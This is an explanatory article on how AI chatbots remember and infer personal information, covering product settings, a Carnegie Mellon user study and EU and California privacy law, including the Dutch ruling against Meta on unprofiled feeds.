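### Rules for health and other sensitive subjects

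The three companies restrict the use of sensitive information in different ways, and Anthropic mainly limits what Claude stores. By default, Claude does not save information on topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice from which the user can turn such memories on. If she does, Claude notifies her whenever it saves one. If she turns the setting off again, Claude removes the sensitive items it had saved. Claude does not save some information even if she asks, including criminal history, immigration status and government ID numbers.

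Google states in *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if the user asks. So even if Gemini has access to an e-mail from a fertility clinic, it is supposed to leave that e-mail out of a holiday plan.

When OpenAI launched memory in 2024, it told Axios that it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering" health details unless the user explicitly asked (*ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025). On its current help page, OpenAI warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory, and recommends a temporary chat without personalisation for anything they want to keep out. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

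Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* suggests letting Claude remember sensitive topics so that it can, for example, account for a gluten allergy when recommending recipes. A user who mentions her allergy but dismisses the notice about this setting will have to mention it again each time she wants a recipe. The same setting also covers her religion and politics, so she cannot allow Claude to remember one of these topics without the others, though she can delete individual entries later.

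Google's wording is less restrictive. If a user has said she is allergic to nuts, Gemini can warn her about the almonds in a macaron without assuming anything. If Gemini has only found a receipt for an adrenaline injector, the warning would rest on an inference about her health, and the injector might be for her child. Asking her about allergies would protect her in both cases without revealing what Gemini had found.

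Using health information can also help people who did not think to ask for it to be used. Axios describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of laboratory results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The woman had provided the results herself, and ChatGPT used them to answer a question about her health.

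### Moving a profile to another company

In March 2026 Google introduced a way to bring memories from other assistants into Gemini. According to Google's *Make the switch*, the user copies a prompt from Gemini's settings into her old assistant, which writes a summary of her preferences for her to paste into Gemini. She can also bring her chat history. Anthropic offers a similar import for Claude. The user uses Anthropic's prompt to ask her old assistant for every stored memory and any context it has learned from past conversations, in her own words where possible.

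This saves the user from explaining herself again and makes it easier to switch to another company's assistant. But the old assistant writes the summary and can leave things out or get them wrong. When Embrace The Red had ChatGPT print its stored notes, details from other parts of the text sometimes turned up in the list of saved memories. The summary also mixes what the user said with what the assistant inferred. "Prefers budget hotels" may have begun as a guess from one cheap booking, but the new assistant receives it as fact. Nobody can trace it back to that booking unless the chats move as well.

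Google's demonstration shows a pasted log, described in its own text as "a durable synthesis" of somebody's memories. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) objects that such a log records less of what a person said than of "what a system decided you meant". The user can at least read and edit the text before pasting it into the new assistant, which may be the most convenient time to check a whole profile. Deleting an entry from the old assistant afterwards does not delete the new company's copy.

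### How 18 people reacted to inferences from their own chats

Monteiro and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, showed their 18 ChatGPT users a tool that started with each person's exported history. It took up to 100 recent conversations, and up to four of the user's messages from each. GPT-4.1 Mini extracted factual observations from these messages, and the tool then searched for related observations from other conversations, giving more weight to recent ones. GPT-5.1 used the observations to write inferences, each with a confidence level and a link to the messages it was based on.

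In the team's illustration, a woman asks for help with a note to her manager requesting sick leave. She mentions that her fever has returned and that she can still send a client some work tonight. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill, and gives this inference a sensitivity score of 84%.

The team based the sensitivity scores on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. A patient expects her doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but would object if he passed them to her employer. GPT-5.1 scored each inference based on the kind of information it contained, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm could follow if others learned of it. The team used these estimates to decide which inferences to show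 people.

The tool produced an average of 411 inferences from 208 messages for each participant. Participants picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. This gave 215 inferences to rate in total, one short of twelve per participant, because one participant had only a single inference about relationships.

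Participants reported much more interest than distress, averaging 4.33 on a five-point scale for "interested", 1.72 for "afraid" and 1.67 for "upset". Several found the tool useful for noticing patterns in their own lives, and one compared it to a journal. They were more comfortable with inferences that they thought a chatbot could use to help them. One participant said that help with writing e-mails was worth the intrusion on their personal boundaries. The low distress may partly reflect who took part, since people who worry a great deal about their chat history are unlikely to upload it to a researcher's website.

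People were much less comfortable with an intrusive inference when it also surprised them. Average comfort was 3.17 out of 5 for the 12 inferences that people found intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for the 23 that they found both intrusive and surprising. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not realised that her chats could reveal it.

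Participants judged 166 inferences accurate, but considered 23 of them not worth the system knowing. Twelve people objected to information crossing from one part of their lives into another. One of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Others did not see how an inference would be useful. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable, including one that gave a participant somebody else's name.

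### Advertisers and outside apps

Participants were almost as wary of advertisers as of outside tools, and even more wary when an inference was about their relationships. The table shows average comfort out of 5.

| Kind of inference | Provider, to improve later chats | Advertisers, to choose advertisements | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
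| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Participants saw the provider as a company they had chosen to deal with, but some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem or trouble managing time. This difference matters because OpenAI has introduced advertisements that depend on the content of a conversation. Participants wanted to approve each action involving outside tools.

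Monteiro and colleagues also estimated how each rating related to comfort when they considered the ratings together. Their model was

$$\log\frac{P(Y>j)}{P(Y\le j)}=\sum_k \beta_k x_k+u_i-\tau_j$$

Y is the comfort rating, j is a point on the scale, and x_k are the other ratings, such as usefulness. u_i accounts for some participants giving higher ratings in general, and τ_j sets the cut-off between one rating and the next. If β for usefulness is 0.89, one more point of usefulness multiplies the odds of a higher comfort rating by exp(0.89), or about 2.4.

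| One more point of | Provider | Advertisers | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | × 2.4 | × 1.0 | × 1.5 |
| Intrusiveness | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.6 |
| Surprise | × 0.9 | × 0.6 | × 0.7 |

People tolerated some intrusion by the provider in return for better help, but usefulness did not make intrusion by advertisers any more acceptable. A company would therefore be wrong to treat users' general willingness to be remembered as consent to targeted advertising.

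Every question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the study cannot separate their effects. People might accept an advertiser's research more readily than its advertisements, or object to the provider itself sending e-mails on their behalf. About half the participants did not distinguish advertisers from outside tools in their reasoning, and one asked what a third-party tool was. Opinions may change as people gain experience with agents that act for them.

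The percentages are also very uncertain because there were only 18 participants. Fourteen of them (78%) were uncomfortable with at least one inference, but even with a random sample of users, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%. The sample wasn't random, as all 18 lived in the United States and most used chatbots daily. The team measured emotions only after people had seen the inferences, so it cannot tell whether the experience made them more or less worried.

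### Whether the controls work

The participants wanted to correct false inferences and restrict the use of true ones. Some also wanted information from a passing task to expire. Current products let users do much of this. Users can edit an entry in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and ChatGPT users can also ask it not to raise a subject. But an edit changes only the text in the profile, and its effect on later answers depends on the model.

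An older test of YouTube shows that a control may have little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a video. Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, and depending on the group, the button sent YouTube one of its own four kinds of feedback or nothing. The researchers counted how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos.

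| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that it does not intend these buttons to block whole topics, but a person who presses "Not interested" probably expects more than an 11% reduction. The figures do not apply to chatbots, because YouTube's recommendations have changed since 2022 and a chatbot's profile is easier to edit than a recommender's record of clicks. The method would still work for chatbots, because a control group whose button sends nothing shows what would have happened anyway.

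Google acknowledges a similar weakness in Gemini. Venkatachary describes a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later. He also warns that Gemini can miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner, or infer that a user likes heavy metal because she bought concert tickets for her brother. Google advises users to correct Gemini in the chat, but Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections.

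Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time with the 2026 memory system, up from 55.3% in 2025. Its accuracy as circumstances changed rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. If ChatGPT follows corrections about as often as other preferences, more than a quarter of corrections would still have no effect.

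Deleting remembered information should be more reliable than correcting it, because a model cannot use text it does not receive. But deletion works only if it removes every copy and the system cannot draw the same conclusion again from the remaining chats. It also does not undo past training on that information. Google trains its models on some prompts and answers, and on the summaries and inferences used to produce them. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out.

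Asking a chatbot whether it has forgotten something is a weak test, since a model may fail to mention a fact and still use it. A better one would give it a task that the fact should influence. Suppose a user has told her assistant that she is vegetarian, and it suggests a meat-free dinner 90% of the time. On an account that has never received this information, the figure is 30%. If it falls to 40% after she deletes the memory, the share of the memory's influence that deletion has removed is

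$$\frac{0.9-0.4}{0.9-0.3}\approx 0.83$$

The comparison with a fresh account matters because some dinners would be meat-free anyway. It would also show whether "Don't mention this again" stops ChatGPT from using a fact or only from mentioning it. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study minded visible recommendations less than an assistant that changed how it talked without saying so. Such changes are the hardest for users to detect on their own.

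### What it costs to check a profile

At ten seconds per item, a user would need less than three minutes to read the 16 notes that Garimella found for the average user, but more than an hour to read the 411 inferences in the Carnegie Mellon study. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it. Their tool produced about two inferences per message, so at the same speed a user would spend about 20 seconds reviewing them for each message she sent. They acknowledge that frequent requests for approval could become an unreasonable burden.

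Checking the entries and removing bad ones can improve answers as well as privacy. About one in six of the inferences that participants rated made them uncomfortable because it was wrong or revealed too much, and many of these would also have made answers worse. A user would get most of the benefit by checking only the entries that affect important decisions, if the product showed her which ones those were.

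Claude's notice about sensitive topics also reduces the effort, by showing the user the choice when the subject comes up, so she does not have to know that the setting exists. But she then decides about a whole group of subjects on the basis of one example. Monteiro and colleagues advise against blanket bans because participants' views varied so much within each category.

Many people will never look at these pages, since users tend to keep the default settings. For them, the defaults determine what the product remembers. BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was on by default everywhere except the EU and some other European countries. Two people who used ChatGPT in the same way and never opened its settings could therefore have had very different profiles, depending on where they lived.

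## European law: the right to a feed without profiling

European law limits what companies may infer about people, which is probably one reason why a chatbot's defaults depend on where its user lives. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, also requires the largest social media platforms to let people turn profiling off. Under Article 38, a very large platform must offer at least one version of each of its recommender systems, such as a feed, that does not rely on profiling. The rule applies to platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Facebook and Instagram in April 2023.

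Facebook and Instagram already had a chronological feed, but both switched users who chose it back to the profiled feed the next time they opened the app. In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta, which owns both apps, over this in Amsterdam and won.

### What counts as profiling

The DSA takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (Prighter, *Article 38 Recommender systems*). The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, for example to predict her interests, health or behaviour. A system that infers an identifiable user's preferences is therefore almost always profiling her.

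A feed of the newest posts from accounts a user follows uses personal data, but it predicts nothing about her. If she instead picks "gardening" from a list of topics, a feed of gardening posts applies her stated preference, which is arguably not profiling. If the feed adds cookery posts because gardeners tend to like them, it is predicting her interests, and she no longer has the option without profiling that Article 38 guarantees.

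Under Article 38, a platform may make the profiled feed the default, as long as users can switch. Article 27(3) requires the switch to be "directly and easily accessible" from the screen where the posts appear, and to let users choose an option and change it at any time. Article 25 bans dark patterns, which are designs that deceive people or impair their ability to choose freely.

### Whether a choice has to last

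None of these articles specifies how long a choice must last, as four organisations, including Bits of Freedom, acknowledged when they complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Their *Complaint against Meta Platforms* (2025) infers from the wording that a choice must persist. People normally use "select" for a lasting choice, and a right to modify a choice "at any time" would be pointless if the choice lapsed by itself. The complaint also notes that Article 25(3) lists repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice as a practice on which the Commission may issue guidance. Meta went further than this by reversing the choice without asking.

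According to the complaint, reaching Facebook's chronological feed on a phone took four taps, while the profiled feed appeared as soon as the app opened. Someone who opened Facebook five times a day would have needed about 7,300 taps a year to return to the feed she had already chosen.

Bits of Freedom then asked an Amsterdam judge for an urgent order because the Netherlands was to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October 2025. According to its summary of the claim, the *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), about 9.9 million people in the Netherlands used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram. Bits of Freedom argued that Meta could comply within two weeks, since X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered such choices.

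### What the judge decided

On 2 October 2025 the judge ruled that Meta was breaking the law. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes his reasoning. He held that choosing the unprofiled feed takes a deliberate action, and that Meta could not treat moving to another part of the app as a deliberate decision to undo that choice. He also held that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. According to a statement Bits of Freedom (2025) issued that day, the judge also found that a choice that does not persist defeats the DSA's aim of giving users genuine control.

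The judge examined separately whether users could find the unprofiled option on each screen. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises his findings:

| Screen | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Acceptable on iPhones and the web, but hidden behind the logo on Android | Hidden in a menu |
| Comments | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Reels (short videos) | Hidden, or visible only after swiping | No unprofiled option |

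He gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist when they move around the app and when they close and reopen it, and to make the option easy to find on the screens that had failed. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €250,000 a day, up to €100 million.

The judge refused to make Meta label its feeds "Profiled" or show a pop-up explaining the alternative. A user who has never heard of the chronological feed may therefore not realise what the switch is for. The order also covers only users in the Netherlands, as Golunova (2025) notes in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*.

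### The appeal and Meta's compliance

Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the elections, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply. On appeal, Meta asked for time until 31 January 2026, because the changes affected the core of its systems and needed approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that Meta needed longer than two weeks, but suspended the order only until 31 December 2025.

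Meta told the court that it made the changes on 6 January 2026, but that about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because of bugs and other technical problems. If the share was the same among Facebook's Dutch users, about 400,000 of them were affected. In its ruling of 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) gave Meta no further time. It also doubled the limit on penalties to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance.

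The appeal did not settle whether the DSA requires platforms to keep a user's choice of feed. Shortly before the hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it does, and said it would contest the point in full proceedings. The interpretation therefore still rests on one judge's ruling in an urgent case. Fabbri reports that Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts.

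Bits of Freedom spent months testing the apps. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), it concludes that Meta now appears to comply with every order, though the two still disagree about whether Meta did so in time. The testing was difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often shows different groups of users different versions of a screen. A tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a refusal to comply.

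Meta maintains that the Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. But the DSA applies directly in every member state, and people can rely on it in their own courts. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling does not create a stricter national standard, and that the EU Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means. By July 2026, according to Fabbri, the Commission had not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3). It had, however, preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

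Bits of Freedom also objected that people who chose the chronological feed lost direct access to functions such as private messages. The appeal court did not consider this complaint because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific demand to it, so it remains unresolved. A platform can discourage people from using a feed by making it inconvenient, even if the feed is easy to find and stays on.

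Fabbri asks whether users will use the control they have gained. Most of the active X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study were on the ranked feed, which was the default. The Commission does not seem to know how often people on other platforms switch to an unprofiled feed, since in August 2025 it was looking for outside experts to model this.

### A feed without profiling, and a company that keeps profiling

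Article 38 covers how a recommender system uses inferences about a user, but it does not clearly stop the company from continuing to make them. A platform could show a user a chronological feed while recording how long she looks at each post, then use that data if she switches back to the personalised feed.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wants to close this gap. Its draft guidelines (EDPB, 2025) would bar a platform from collecting and processing data to profile a user while she has the option without profiling turned on. Platforms would also have to present the two options equally, without nudging people towards profiling. In its response, Meta objects that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains these requirements. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported in November 2025 that the final version was still to come.

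The GDPR also gives people a right to object to profiling, but its strength depends on how the company justifies the profiling. If the company relies on its own "legitimate interests", the user can object for reasons specific to her situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. If the profiling is for direct marketing, she needs no reason and the company must always stop. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. But if the company claims to need the profile to fulfil its contract with her, the right to object does not apply, and she would have to argue that the service could work without the profile.

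A separate rule restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The Board thinks showing someone particular content could occasionally count as such a decision. Meta says this misapplies the rule to ordinary recommendations.

### When questions reveal an illness

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and several other traits. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers data that reveal such a trait only indirectly. Lithuania had required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse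 or partner. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

Two later rulings extend the protection further. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of people across other websites (C-252/21), the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even if the medicines are probably, but not certainly, for the customer.

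Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why she is always thirsty, which cereals have the least sugar, and whether tingling feet are a bad sign. The chatbot infers that she may have diabetes and adds this to her profile. Under these rulings, the entry is health data. The rule applies even if she never mentioned diabetes, the guess is wrong, or the company built its memory system to record hobbies. For a consumer chatbot, the most realistic exception is explicit consent, and agreeing to general terms of service is not enough.

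If the questions were about her mother, the entry is wrong about the user and may contain health data about the mother, who has not agreed to this. A chatbot can avoid much of this problem by keeping the inference out of the profile. It can still answer the user's questions, mention that the symptoms together justify a blood test, and ask before saving anything about her health. Claude's default of not saving health information is close to this.

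Her questions may themselves be health data, since anyone who read them could make the same deduction. The company might then need her explicit consent to process them at all. The Court developed its rule in cases about public declarations, web tracking and shopping, so whether it covers private conversations is open to argument. A strict reading would also make most of a chat history sensitive, because a surname can suggest ethnicity and a lunch order can suggest religion. But a narrower rule would let a company infer an illness it isn't allowed to ask about.

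The restrictions are tighter for advertising. Tech Policy Press explains in *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* that the DSA bans online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted advertisements. The ban applies even when users consent.

### A right to reasonable inferences

For most inferences, which are not about sensitive traits, the law concentrates on how a company collects data and gives people much less help in challenging what the company concludes. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticised this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but it is hard to prove that a prediction such as "likely to miss a payment" is inaccurate.

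They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person it concerns could then challenge the inference if she considered it unreasonable.

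For the diabetes example, a company might plausibly defend her questions as a basis for suggesting a blood test. It could hardly defend them as a basis for setting her insurance premium. The requirement of reliability would need careful wording. Suppose 8% of users have diabetes, and the system flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. It classifies 88% of users correctly, which sounds reliable. But the chance that a flagged user has diabetes is only

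$$\frac{0.6\times0.08}{0.6\times0.08+0.1\times0.92}\approx 0.34$$

About two in three of the "may have diabetes" entries would be wrong, so a company should have to report how often its stored entries are correct, as well as its overall accuracy.

One objection to the proposal is that existing law already covers much of it. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly and keep them accurate, and regulators could apply those duties to inferences without a new right. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that the Court has read people's rights over assessments narrowly. In 2014, for example, it held that asylum applicants had no right of access to the legal analysis itself in their files. Its later rulings have read these rights more broadly, which weakens their argument but does not refute it.

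The proposal also requires somebody to decide which inferences are acceptable, but Monteiro and colleagues found that people's views differed widely even about inferences of the same kind. A regulator's general standard could block help that one user wants and permit an inference that another hates. Companies may resist disclosing their methods, claiming that they are trade secrets. Testing whether an inference about illness is accurate also requires knowing who is ill, so companies might have to collect more sensitive data. Finally, the proposal covers only high-risk inferences, which excludes most of what feeds and chatbots do. Thousands of guesses that someone likes angry posts determine what she reads, even though no single guess is an important decision.

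### Proposed changes to the European rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. A leaked earlier draft would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. That would have reversed the 2022 ruling, and a chatbot's guess that a user has diabetes might have lost its protection. The Commission left this change out of its formal proposal.

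The proposal does add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer who found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop them from affecting the system's answers. The exception might cover illnesses mentioned in scraped training text, but it would be difficult to extend to a profile that stores a user's illness in order to use it.

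Another change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic way to identify the person. This would matter less for a chatbot with named accounts than for the companies that receive data from it. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The Parliament and the Council must agree on the package before any of it becomes law.

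### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act deals with inferences more explicitly than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave the opinion that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks for her data, whether it generated them internally or bought them, but does not have to reveal the trade secrets behind them. His opinion does not bind the courts, but they usually give such opinions weight.

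| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before inferring an illness | The company needs explicit consent or another exception | The company generally needs no consent, but the user can tell it to limit its use of sensitive data |
| If the company was not trying to infer anything | The protection still applies | The right to limit use does not apply |
| Seeing the inference | On request | On request |
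| Deleting the inference | The company must delete it if, for example, she withdraws the consent it relied on | The right covers data collected from the user, so it may not cover an inference |

The second row could matter a lot for chatbots. A Californian company could argue that it stored a conversation about thirst and sugar only to continue it later, so the user has no right to limit how the company uses it. That argument would fail once the company used the conversation to conclude that she has diabetes. Even where the right applies, the company may use the data to provide a service that an average user would reasonably expect, and it could say that this includes remembering an illness.
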